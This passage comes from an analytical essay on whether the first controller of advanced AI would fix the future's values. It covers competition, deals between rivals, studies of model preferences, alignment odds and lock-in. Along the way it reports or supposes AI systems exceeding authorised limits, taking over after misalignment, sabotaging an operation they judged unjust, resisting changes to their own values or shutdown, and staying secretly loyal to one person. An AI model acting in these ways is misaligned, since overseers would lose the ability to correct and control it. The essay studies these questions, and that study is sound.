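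The group with good values also wouldn't have to burn the last stars it reached. Near the end of settlement, few places would be left to race to, so it could use its resources instead of sacrificing them for speed. If it split the reachable universe evenly with a purely expansionist rival, and neither wasted much of its own half, the result could be half as good as if the group had everything. That is a large loss, but a far better outcome than the selection argument's prediction that almost nothing good would remain.

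### When copying doesn't work

The strategy requires waiting to act on one's values, and some values don't allow that. If the religious developer's faith requires rest every week, running his factories seven days a week for ten thousand years and resting afterward would break that rule more than half a million times. Someone who refuses to lie, torture or attack civilians has the same problem if doing those things helps a rival win. And a group that cares about suffering can't simply copy a strategy that depends on creating billions of miserable workers, because the group would count that suffering as a loss even if it won.

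A controller who wants to keep people alive also has a weakness. People need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and an enemy can threaten them to extract concessions. A rival whose AI systems don't care about any living thing doesn't have this weakness.

Controllers also have to make successors. Suppose one controller pauses for a month every two years to check that his next generation of AI shares his values, while a rival never checks. If the economy would otherwise grow by 10% a year, pausing lowers his growth rate by about 0.4 percentage points, and a rival starting with 1% of the resources catches up in about 1,100 years. But the rival's own values probably won't survive either, because it never checks that its successors share them. Competition would therefore favour carelessness about values, but not any particular values. Even this effect is limited, because a group whose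 successors have nothing in common with it isn't really passing anything on.

Less reflective groups may gain in the same way. A controller who wants to think before launching probes in every direction could lose the best territory to one who launches them without considering whether to. This is a problem for people who hope that reflection will make controllers agree, since those who reflect longest may have the least power when they finish.

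Taken literally, the strategy-stealing assumption is far too strong, because it implies that good values are at no disadvantage against any imaginable rival, including one that lacks a particular scruple. But someone has to create that rival, or it has to arise by chance and survive long enough to grow. Many dangerous competitors, like the paperclip-maker, want resources for some further purpose and could agree to stop fighting over them. Groups that want expansion for its own sake may be rare at first, so the selection argument depends on whether anyone can stop them while they are still small.

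According to Bostrom, under certain conditions the only possible remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits make future life forms successful. Such a policy could forbid people to build AI systems whose only goal is to expand, or tax expansion heavily enough to make it unprofitable. A body able to enforce these rules everywhere would be powerful enough to become a tyranny, or to protect its favourites and prevent anyone from trying anything new. The identity of the first controller would also matter again, because whoever set the rules would decide which values survived.

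### Letting AI systems do the competing

Another way to protect values is to separate the people who hold them from the competition. The libertarian and religious developers could each have their AI systems earn money, defend territory and keep them safe, while the developers took as long as they liked to decide what they wanted. Researchers call this decoupling deliberation from competition. Rivals would give up less than under a truce, which would have to halt any economic growth that might later give one side an advantage.

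Without AI, people can put off ethical reflection while they compete for resources only to a limited extent, because someone who plans to get rich first and think about ethics later may have different values by then. Once AI systems did all the competing, their controller's own contribution would be too small to matter, so he would have no reason to let competition change his values. But the AI systems would need to be aligned. Otherwise, by the time he had decided what he wanted, they might use his resources for something else.

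Persuasion is harder to prevent. The two developers need to talk to learn from each other, but each would also have a motive to mislead the other, and to get smarter quickly to do it well. The experiments in which AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters suggest that this danger is real. The developers could deliberate apart, but they would lose whatever they might have taught each other, and each might return unwilling to bargain in good faith.

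The contest would also keep changing their bargaining positions while they deliberated. Like the United States and China in the earlier example, they would have to make a deal before either was far ahead. If their AI systems compete quickly, slow deliberation may leave no time for that. One unusual suggestion is that they agree not to look at the results until they have made a deal.

Protecting people from competition also has a drawback, because a community that reasons badly about factual questions would normally lose ground to one that reasons well. If its AI systems guarantee its share of the universe however badly it reasons, it can use that share for something absurd. Rivals could keep some forms of competition, such as competing to offer the best place to live, without going back to wars or arms races. A careful group could also check whether its own habits would fail in open competition,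 though the groups that most need to check may be the least likely to do so.

### Would patient altruists win?

Selection might even favour good values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the argument that altruists will come to own more of the world because they are more patient. Someone who cares equally about present and future people has a reason to invest now and help more people later. Altruists might also choose to have more children.

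Let r be the annual return on wealth and let c be the share of wealth that a group spends each year. Its wealth then grows at roughly

r − c

a year. If everyone earns 5%, a group that spends 2% of its wealth grows by 3%, and a group that spends 3% grows by 2%. Starting with 1% of the world's wealth, the thriftier group would draw level in about 460 years without persuading or coercing anyone.

But the calculation is the same for anyone patient. A miser who wants to own a million galaxies in the distant future will save as much as a patient altruist, and more than an altruist who gives his money to the hungry today. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that patient people can be selfish or follow a misguided ideology. It might even be right to give less weight to the future, in which case selection would favour a mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that patient people have enough time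 to win. If people make the major decisions about the future this century and those decisions last, an advantage that takes 460 years to develop comes too late.

This argument gives some reason to expect that people who care about the long run will end up controlling it, but much less reason to expect them to want any particular outcome.

### Could competition create good values?

In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that competition need not strip out everything worth having, because human kindness, friendship and love themselves came from fierce competition. A group whose members help each other can defeat a collection of individuals who don't. Such a group then needs ways to stop freeloaders, and anger at cheats and ideas of justice and duty serve that purpose. He thinks societies of AI systems might develop similar values for the same reasons.

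He also denied that competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single type has driven out the rest. Once a type becomes common, others gain by exploiting its weaknesses, which limits its success. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. It weakens the convergence argument even if AI systems never become kind, because competition that supports many ways of life can produce different mixtures from different starting points. Animals still carry bodily features inherited from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite constant competition. The first controller could have a similarly lasting influence, though it would be hard to predict which of his values would last.

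Millidge gave six conditions for cooperative values to evolve. Many agents must have roughly equal power, and their dealings must usually be able to benefit both sides. Cheating must be possible, so that values which discourage it have a purpose, but agents must also be able to police it. They must remember one another's conduct and communicate well. Finally, they must lack the computing power to work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them most, which makes a simple rule like "never steal" useful.

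A standard game illustrates why equal power matters. Two agents meet repeatedly, and each time they choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again, and let d be the probability, after each meeting, that they will meet again. Always cooperating earns an expected total of 3 ÷ (1 − d) points, while cheating from the start earns 5 + d ÷ (1 − d). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as cheating if d is at least 50%.

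Now suppose one agent is so strong that it gets 2.9 points a round even when the other refuses to cooperate. It has less to lose if the partnership ends, so it should cooperate only if d is above 95%. If it could get 3 points on its own, it would cheat however likely the two were to meet again.

Millidge himself raised several reasons why AI systems might not meet his conditions. They might be able to read each other's thoughts, which would make trust unnecessary. They might merge instead of trading, or care so single-mindedly about one thing that they had nothing to exchange. They might also have enough computing power to calculate every decision afresh. Most damaging, his explanation of why empires stay small may not apply to AI. A pharaoh had to send a general to conquer new land, and the general might make himself pharaoh, but an AI could send a copy of itself. Without such rebellions,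 successful AI systems could keep growing and joining together, and Millidge conceded that everything might eventually end up under a single mind. He hoped that minds would join it only if its values appealed to them.

Commenters on Millidge's talk further objected that cooperating for strategic advantage differs from caring about someone. An agent that helps its ally for strategic reasons will betray the ally as soon as the strategy changes, and a society of such agents could be peaceful without containing any friendship. They also objected that cooperation may leave out the weak. Humans developed kindness mostly towards others of similar power and have often treated other species badly, so AI systems that were scrupulously fair to one another might still treat people as people treat chickens.

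I think these objections are good reasons not to rely on competition, but the talk shows that competition's results are harder to predict than the bleakest accounts suggest. Some good things are also useful for nearly any purpose. Even a group that wants only to expand needs knowledge and impressive engineering, and if consciousness comes with any sufficiently intelligent mind, that group's world would contain experiences of some kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would be enough for a future close to the best. A group that values knowledge for its own sake will pursue more of it than one that only needs it to expand, and a good that competition doesn't reward at all might not survive.

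### How long competition would have to last

For competition to erase the first controller's values, it has to continue. If his values slow his growth by g a year, the ratio of his resources to his rival's shrinks over t years to

e^(−g × t)

of what it was. With a handicap of 0.1% a year, 90% of the original ratio remains after a century, 37% after a thousand years and less than a hundredth of 1% after ten thousand. A contest that ended within a century would therefore leave him nearly where he began. It might end because one power became a hegemon, or because holding territory turned out to be much cheaper than seizing it.

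For competition to override the first controller's values, his rivals must also have an advantage that he can't copy. If he can adopt their methods and keep his own goals, his values survive the contest. That would do him little good if the contest never ended, because he would keep postponing everything he wanted. But rivals who are all postponing what they want have a reason to agree to stop. The danger to his values comes from a rival that gains by doing something he can't bring himself to do, doesn't want the contest to end, and isn't stopped before it grows too strong.

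## Would the values of the AI systems count for more than those of their builders?

Even if the libertarian developer wins the race, keeps his lead, and remains a libertarian after years of reflection, he will still depend on his AI systems to carry out his plans. If he can't make them want what he wants, or if AI systems turn out much alike no matter who trains them, their values could shape the future more than his.

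People give different reasons for thinking that the values of AI systems would count for more than those of their builders. Some expect alignment to fail, so that AI systems with goals nobody intended take over whichever developer goes first. Others expect developers who use similar data and methods to end up with similar systems. A third argument is that AI will soon advise and act for nearly everyone, so its habits will affect the future whoever uses it. These arguments have different implications for whether it matters who wins the race. A takeover would make the builder's values irrelevant. But if an AI gets its habits from the company that trained it, widespread reliance on AI makes the builder more important.

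### A race that nobody wins

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put the most drastic version in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligent AI made with anything like present methods. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers don't write goals into an AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody can read its goals off the numbers.
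2. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training. They lead to different behaviour once the system has options that it never had before.
3. A system far more capable than people, with goals they don't share, would take the resources it wanted and leave nobody able to stop it.
4. All the leading developers use much the same methods, so this would happen to any of them.

Someone who accepts all of this has no reason to prefer the libertarian developer to the religious one based on their values, but might still prefer whichever one would cancel the project.

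Developers don't yet determine everything their systems do. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. If that is right, it is good evidence that training doesn't always produce the behaviour a developer intends. It is much weaker evidence for a takeover, because a system can overstep its instructions on a task without having any larger goal. The builder still made a difference in this case. By the same account, OpenAI tested the model and held it back, whereas a developer that tested less, or was more afraid of falling behind, might have released it.

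Other people doubt that misaligned AIs would take over at all. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that, more likely, no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. Barnett expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property. Since trade benefits both sides, he thinks they may well leave people better off. In that case, AIs with unintended goals would become one more group in society, and the first controller's values would survive alongside theirs. But AIs that work faster and copy themselves would probably grow faster than people do, and so gain a larger and larger share of resources. People would also be relying on the AIs to keep respecting human property after the AIs no longer had to.

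A builder who failed to give an AI the right goals might still be able to make a deal with it. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill considers an early misaligned AI with a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars. If the AI values money in direct proportion to its amount, it will not accept less than $500 trillion. A cautious AI would accept far less. For example, if it valued every tenfold increase equally, as the two countries did in Moorhouse's example, and would be left with $1 if it failed, the gamble would be worth only about $32 million to it.

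MacAskill therefore wants developers to train AIs to be risk-averse and then offer them income, or bounties for admitting that they are misaligned. But an AI can't sue a company that breaks its promise, and it may suspect that the offer is only a test. The risk aversion also has to come from the same kind of training that failed to instil the right goals. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) reply in *The importance of AI character* that some traits, such as a dislike of AIs holding power, may be easier to instil than a preference for one very specific outcome. If they are right, two builders who both failed to instil the right goals could end up in quite different situations.

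### Would every failure lead to the same future?

Who builds advanced AI could matter even if AI systems took over, because different builders' mistakes could lead to different AI-run worlds. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this possibility in a 2018 post, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He used "aligned" to mean that an AI tries to do what its operators want, so an unaligned AI could still want something good.

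According to the summary in *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, Christiano separated two reasons for caring about an AI. It might be able to suffer, in which case people ought to treat it well. Or its preferences might be good, in which case the world would go well if it got its way. The first reason can easily apply without the second, since a being that can suffer may still be a terrible ruler. Christiano thought that people who would be happy for AI "descendants" whatever they chose were relying on a comparison with children. He suggested comparing AI instead to powerful corporations that act as if mostly indifferent to people.

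To show that a good unaligned AI is possible, he described an odd way to build one. We would simulate the Earth and let evolution run, restarting as often as necessary, until a civilisation appeared. When it was slightly less mature than ours, we would show it the real world and hand over control. These beings would be unaligned because nobody had given them our goals. But they might have families, friendships and moral arguments, and we could test how they behave before letting them out. The Golden Rule gives us some reason to be generous to them, since we would hope for the same in their place.

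One objection is that this civilisation would be a good successor only because its values overlapped with ours, so it would be aligned after all. This depends partly on the definition of alignment. If alignment means pursuing the goals the developer intended, an AI can be misaligned and still be decent.

Christiano strongly preferred building an aligned AI, even if people knew how to build an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. He reasoned that people with an aligned AI can take their time deciding whether to hand over control, but can't take it back once they have given it away. He still thought the question of which AIs would be good successors was urgent and neglected, and called it his best guess for the most important question in moral philosophy.

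*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* goes further and blames low expectations on a stereotype. It argues that many people picture the paperclipper, or assume that without extraordinary efforts an AI's preferences will be alien or random. Its only evidence that this image drives people's opinions is a Twitter poll, which is weak. Still, a developer who trains an AI on human writing isn't choosing its goals at random. MacAskill and Davidson also think that some of what developers try to instil might carry over to a system that turns out misaligned. Such a system might, for example, be more inclined to reflect or have better views about what is worth creating. This doesn't settle whether an AI-run future would be worth nearly as much as a human-run one, but the builder could affect the answer.

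### Do different builders' models want the same things?

Even if alignment goes reasonably well, the builder may not matter much, because AI systems from different companies may acquire similar values anyway. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure this similarity. It tested 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

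The researchers showed a model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, swapping the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each one. Then they looked for a set of scores that would account for the choices. In their statistical model, outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for the model not always giving the same answer. The chance of choosing x over y is

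P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If x scores one point higher than y and both spreads are 1, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 76% of the time.

Scores of this kind fitted the larger models' choices well. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x in under 1% of the sets of three options that the researchers sampled, while small models did so much more often. The larger models chose as if they had a fairly consistent ranking, whether or not a language model wants anything in the way a person does.

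Mazeika and colleagues compared pairs of models by the cosine similarity of their scores, which is 1 if the two lists of scores are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. More capable models, as measured by a standard test of knowledge, had more similar scores. This held across different families of models. On a separate set of 150 American policy proposals, most of the models clustered close together, while the simulated politicians included for comparison ranged from left to right. The researchers suggest that the models are similar because developers train large models on overlapping data, but they didn't test this explanation.

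The results support the claim that builders matter less than they think, with some qualifications. One is that small models give noisier answers, and noise makes any two lists look less alike than they are. Let r₁ and r₂ be the reliability of each model's scores, meaning the share of their variation that would reappear if the researchers repeated the test. For correlations, which work much like cosine similarity here, the standard formula is

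measured similarity = true similarity × √(r₁ × r₂)

Larger models could seem to converge just because they answer more consistently. If two models have a true similarity of 0.8 but reliabilities of only 0.5, their measured similarity is 0.4. With reliabilities of 0.95, it is 0.76. Greater consistency is probably part of the explanation, since Mazeika and colleagues found that large models are more coherent, but it probably isn't all of it.

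An average over 500 outcomes can also hide disagreement about the few that matter most. Suppose two models score every outcome either +1 or −1 and agree on all but ten. Their similarity is (490 − 10) ÷ 500, or 0.96. If those ten outcomes concern who should hold power and what rights digital minds should have, the models would still build very different worlds.

It is also unclear how well these choices predict what the models would do. Forcing a model to pick "A" or "B" is an unnatural way to find out what it values. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that models' answers to direct questions about values are inconsistent and depend heavily on wording. Models may even favour an option because of its position in the list. Mazeika and colleagues controlled for position by swapping the options and averaging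 the results. They also asked some open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option they had scored highest more than 60% of the time. That is much better than chance, given how many paintings a museum holds, but the scores still failed to predict many answers.

Some of the values the researchers found look like accidents. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. OpenAI presumably intended neither, and the researchers note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. So a model can have values that its builder didn't choose or notice.

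Builders may still be able to change these values. In a further experiment, Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its choices would match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, even in situations the training had not covered. If developers can do this reliably, today's models may be similar because they have put little effort into making their models' values different. A developer with strong religious convictions might try much harder to give a model distinct values.

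### Similar words and similar values

What models write provides a second line of evidence. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real questions with no single right answer, chose 100 of them, and asked more than 70 models to answer each one 50 times. They converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then used these to calculate how similar the answers were. Among the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. A DeepSeek model from China and an OpenAI model from the United States both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

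A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues note that answers drawn at random from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but say this isn't a matched baseline. Answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if they express different ideas.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as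 often as these pairs did.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the metaphors about time, which Jiang and colleagues had grouped into two clusters, rivers and weavers. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and only 13.6% a weaver. Less common images included glaciers and candles. Time was also one of the topics with the least varied answers among the 12 they tried, and changing the instructions was enough to make the answers more varied. They conclude that nobody has yet established whether the "hivemind" exists. In particular, nobody has measured how similar people's answers to the same questions are.

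Even a firm finding that AI systems write alike would bear only indirectly on who should build advanced AI. Two people who both describe time as a river can still disagree about religion strongly enough to go to war. Similar writing by AI systems might make people's writing and thinking more uniform over the years, as Jiang and colleagues worry, but it is weak evidence of what the systems would do with power. The measurements of preferences are more relevant, despite their weaknesses.

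### The builder's mark

Buyl and colleagues inferred models' opinions from how they described political figures, rather than asking for those opinions directly. They chose 3,991 figures, nearly all from the past century or so, and asked 19 models to describe every one of them in each of the six official United Nations languages that the model supported. In a new conversation, they then showed the model its own description and asked how favourably the writer seemed to regard the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Ordinary users ask for descriptions like these, so this method should reveal more about normal behaviour than a questionnaire does.

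The models' attitudes differed by region. Compared with American models answering in English, Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, and less favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Models from Arab countries stood out most. Attitudes also differed within countries. American companies' models varied significantly in how they treated figures associated with progressive causes, roughly as the companies' reputations would suggest.

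The models' assessments varied with their origin, but the same model also gave different assessments depending on the language of the question. So some of the gap between Chinese and American models may come from what people have written in each language, without anyone having chosen it. Teuken, a small German model, may show the effect of deliberate choice. Its developers designed it to reflect European values better than models centred on English, and its answers in French and Spanish were clear outliers. But this is one case, and small models can be outliers for other reasons.

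The finding that models are converging seems to conflict with the finding that they reflect the politics of their creators, partly because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues compared whole lists of scores, so everything that models have in common counted towards their similarity. Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average assessment before comparing regions, which removes what the models share and magnifies their differences. Suppose that all models rate Nelson Mandela highly and a notorious murderer badly, but disagree about a dozen living politicians. The first method would correctly show strong similarity, and the second would correctly show a clear political divide.

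Both studies used models from 2024 or early 2025, so neither shows what the much more capable systems of late 2026 are like. GPT-5.2's unusual reluctance to promote a conspiracy theory in the persuasion experiments suggests that companies' models still differ. MacAskill and Davidson also see meaningful differences between Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. The evidence so far is consistent with models sharing a large set of values, probably inherited from human writing, while developers control a smaller set. Whether the shared values or the developer's matter more depends on what the systems are deciding. The shared values are probably enough for most everyday requests. Rival controllers would be more likely to differ over questions that depend on the developer's values, such as who may criticise the government.

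### The character of the world's workforce

AI systems can affect the future without seizing power, because people already ask them for help with decisions. MacAskill and Davidson use "character" for the stable dispositions that govern how an AI behaves when it faces an ethically significant or ambiguous choice. Character can come from training or from instructions and filters the company adds later. A system that rigidly follows a list of rules also has a character in this sense.

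One argument for the importance of AI systems' values starts from decisions that individuals made at critical moments. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received an alert that American missiles were on their way. Protocol required him to report it, but he judged it a false alarm and didn't. In 1991, the commanders of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters were sheltering from a coup, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems hold jobs throughout the economy and the armed forces, some of them will eventually face choices like these, and others will advise leaders who do.

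MacAskill and Davidson say that the decision whether AIs should follow their consciences has very large effects, though they don't say that AIs should always do so. In one of their examples, a member of a doomsday cult is ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment from various suppliers, and an AI that manages a company's deliveries notices the pattern. It alerts the authorities if its developer trained it to act as a good citizen, but does nothing if it was trained only to do its job. In another example, an army uses an AI of excellent character in a controversial operation. The AI reasonably concludes that the operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president then accuses the company of building an ideological weapon, and the army switches to a competitor's model that does as it is told.

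Small effects on ordinary conversations could also add up. If 100 million people asked an AI how to vote, and the way it answered changed the minds of 1% of them, a million votes would change, and an election can be decided by fewer. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill expects people to hand over more and more decisions as they come to trust their AI advisers, often without strong views about what the advisers should do. A handful of AI companies, and sometimes only a few people within each, would then decide how these systems use their discretion.

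This is sometimes taken as a reason to think that it doesn't matter who is in charge. It's better described as a reason to be careful about who "in charge" refers to. If every government relies on the same company's AI, it may matter less which government comes out ahead, but the company's choices will affect decisions in which it has no formal say. The character of AI makes the builder less important only if something other than the builder determines that character. (An AI secretly loyal to one person is a separate danger, since it would serve that person's ambitions whatever character it showed to everyone else.)

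### Would customers and rivals decide instead?

Competition might determine the character of AI systems, which MacAskill and Davidson consider the main objection to their view. A company that makes its AI preachy or uncooperative loses customers to one that doesn't, and an army won't buy weapons that object to orders. Companies might also let users choose the character they prefer, so that AI systems would reflect their users' values. If an AI objects to a request, people will often rephrase the request or use a different system. And many tasks leave no room for character, because the answer is either right or wrong.

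Training on human writing may also produce only a few types of character, and developers may find it hard to create others. Every builder would then get one of those few types, whatever it wanted. This would connect the argument about character to the evidence on similar preferences.

MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures narrow the range a great deal, but they think the pressures still leave room for more than one outcome. Companies with very different cultures survive in the same market today. If one developer gets far enough ahead, it may have no competitors when its choices matter most. If progress is fast, there may not be time for competition to weed out choices that carry only a slight commercial disadvantage. And people often don't know what they want from an AI until they see what it offers. Someone with no firm opinion about how to vote, for example, would be content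 with many kinds of answer.

Competition also has little effect on how AI systems behave in rare events. Constitutional crises hardly ever happen, so nobody chooses an AI model for how it would act in one. A developer can therefore decide how its systems should behave in such a crisis with almost no loss of revenue.

Early choices may also influence later ones. People used to AIs with ethical commitments might be horrified by one that helps with anything legal, while people used to AIs as tools might resent one that objects. Either expectation could be stable, and companies would build to suit whichever one the public had. AI systems will also help train their successors, so how long an early builder's influence lasts depends on how much each generation passes on. If each keeps 90% of the distinctive character of the one before, 35% remains after ten generations and almost nothing after a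 hundred. If each keeps 99.9%, about 90% remains after a hundred. MacAskill told Wiblin that the character of today's AIs might set a precedent for superintelligence, which would make writing an AI's constitution "like writing instructions to god", though most of the impact he foresees is in the near term.

Governments will make their own demands once they see what the systems can do. The United States government won't accept an AI that would ever try to overthrow it, and the Chinese leadership will object to foreign armies using AI that would help to overthrow the Communist Party. MacAskill and Davidson suggest settling such questions early through "compromise alignment", which means working out what behaviour a broad coalition of powerful parties could accept, then letting them verify that the systems comply. If it worked, the two developers would have to build to much the same specification,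 and the race between them would matter less. This would be like the deals between rivals discussed earlier, but over how AI systems behave instead of territory.

### The better alignment works, the more the builder matters

The better alignment works, the more it matters who builds advanced AI. If alignment works perfectly, a developer with bad goals gets an AI with bad goals, so the outcome depends on who the developer is. If it doesn't work at all, the developer's goals have no effect on the AI.

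A simple formula shows how this works. Let v be the value of the future if a builder's AI is aligned, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100. Let m be the value if it isn't, and let a be the chance that alignment works. The expected value of that builder winning is

V = a × v + (1 − a) × m

If two builders have the same chance of success, a, and would fail in the same way, the difference between them is a times the difference in v. Most of the difference in their values carries through to the future when a is 90%, but hardly any does when a is 5%.

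But builders don't all have the same chance of success. One may test its systems thoroughly, delay releases and spend heavily on safety research, while another does the minimum. If m is the same for both, the difference between builders A and B is

V(A) − V(B) = a(A) × (v(A) − v(B)) + (a(A) − a(B)) × (v(B) − m)

The first part of the sum comes from the difference in their values and the second from the difference in their caution. Suppose A is careful but has unattractive values, so its aligned future would be worth 40, while B is careless but has better values, so its aligned future would be worth 60. A misaligned takeover would be worth nothing.

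| How hard alignment is | Chance A succeeds | Chance B succeeds | Expected value if A wins | Expected value if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 97% | 39.6 | 58.2 |
| Difficult | 90% | 50% | 36 | 30 |
| Very difficult | 5% | 1% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If alignment is easy, carelessness does little harm and B's better values decide the matter. If it is impossible, it doesn't matter who wins, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the case as long as developers use present methods. Caution matters most in between, when an extra year of testing might determine whether alignment succeeds. The careful builder is then the better choice in this example, despite its values. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The risk that alignment fails makes it irrelevant who wins only if alignment would fail almost regardless of what the builder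 does.

The ranking also depends on what a misaligned AI would do with the future, so Christiano's question matters here too. In the difficult case, raising m from 0 to 30 gives A an expected value of 39 and B, the careless builder, 45, which puts B ahead. The two are equal when m is 15. People who think that AIs would make reasonably good successors should therefore worry less about carelessness and more about the values of whoever manages to control them.

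Alignment will probably be a matter of degree. A system might adopt its developer's religion but not his tolerance, or obey him on everything except being switched off. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to choose outcomes in which their own values would later change, although this was only a stated preference and no model resisted a change. If that tendency persisted in far more capable systems, a builder who got the values slightly wrong at first might find them hard to correct.

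A developer's caution also depends on how closely a rival is following. Suppose that if B were as careful as A, it would have a 90% chance of success, and its winning would have an expected value of 54, but it would lose the race. B hurries because it thinks A's values are worse, and its chance of success drops to 50%. B wins, and the expected value of the future is 30, when it would have been 36 if B had let A win. With these numbers, hurrying is worthwhile only if B's chance of success stays above 60%. A developer who is convinced that the winner's values matter enormously can therefore take so much risk that no one's values shape the future.

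## How could the first controller's values last indefinitely?

Many rulers have wanted their way of doing things to last forever, and none has succeeded. People who think the first controller of advanced AI could succeed usually argue that past regimes changed for a handful of reasons, and that advanced AI could remove all of them.

### Why regimes have changed so far

Rulers die, and their successors hold different views. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, gives North Korea as another example, where the regime tried to stay the same from one leader to the next, but the leaders differed in personality, health and competence.

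Ageing may end fewer dictatorships than this suggests. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also mention a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If that is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and stopping ageing would not by itself produce thousand-year reigns.

Coups and revolutions have ended many regimes. Some succeeded because the army or the police joined in or stood aside, and others despite resistance from the regime's supporters. New inventions have changed societies more slowly. Farming led large groups of people to live close together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Foreigners have also ended regimes or forced them to change. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before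 Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. Japan had almost eliminated guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853, and its government then rearmed, presumably out of fear.

These causes can reinforce one another. A 2005 post on Econlib describes a "totalitarian dilemma". A totalitarian regime needs successors who believe in it, and contact with freer countries weakens their belief. But if the regime cuts its future leaders off from those countries, it falls dangerously behind. The post concludes that the great dangers are any technology that solves the problem of succession and political movement towards world government.

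| Cause of change | How advanced AI could remove it | What this would require |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | Rulers stop ageing, or AI systems that never age take over from them | AI systems or copied minds that keep the ruler's values |
| Rebellion by supporters | AI systems do the work of soldiers, police and officials | Reliable alignment |
| Popular revolt | Loyal AI systems outnumber and watch the population | A large lead in weapons and wealth |
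| Invention | Society discovers nearly everything there is to discover | Technology that stops changing, or a lead too big for inventions to upset |
| Foreign rivals | One power dominates the world, or nobody can profitably attack anyone else | Hegemony or strong defence-dominance |

### Storing values exactly

Suppose the religious developer wins the race, nobody can challenge him, and he wants the world to honour his faith forever. He could write down his creed, but other people would have to interpret it. The people who wrote the Bible recorded too little of their views for anyone to know what they would think of a new technology.

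Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think he could store a mind instead. If whole-brain emulation becomes possible, he could keep a working copy of his brain on a computer. If it doesn't, he could train an AI system to understand his faith, and spend years discussing with it how his rules apply to unusual cases. Either way, later generations could ask the stored mind questions and get answers. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant by the Constitution.

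A stored mind would be of little use if errors crept into it. Computers can prevent this because they store information as separate digits, so a machine can compare several copies and correct any digit that differs from the majority. Let e be the chance that a given copy of a digit goes wrong in a year, and suppose that errors strike different copies independently. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is

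3e² − 2e³

Suppose a mind is stored in several copies, and every year a machine compares them and sets each binary digit to the value most copies have. If each digit in each copy independently has a 1% chance of becoming wrong in a year, the chance that most copies of a given digit are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 4 in 10^27 with 35. With 35 copies, a mind that takes up 10^15 binary digits, or 125 terabytes, would have less than a 1% chance of acquiring even one wrong digit in a billion years. Real storage is far more reliable than this, and real error-correcting codes need much less duplication.

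The same method works for running a mind as well as storing it. Several machines carry out each step and pass the most common result to the next step. The number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the total number of steps, so a computation with 10^24 steps needs about twice as many machines per step as one with 10^12.

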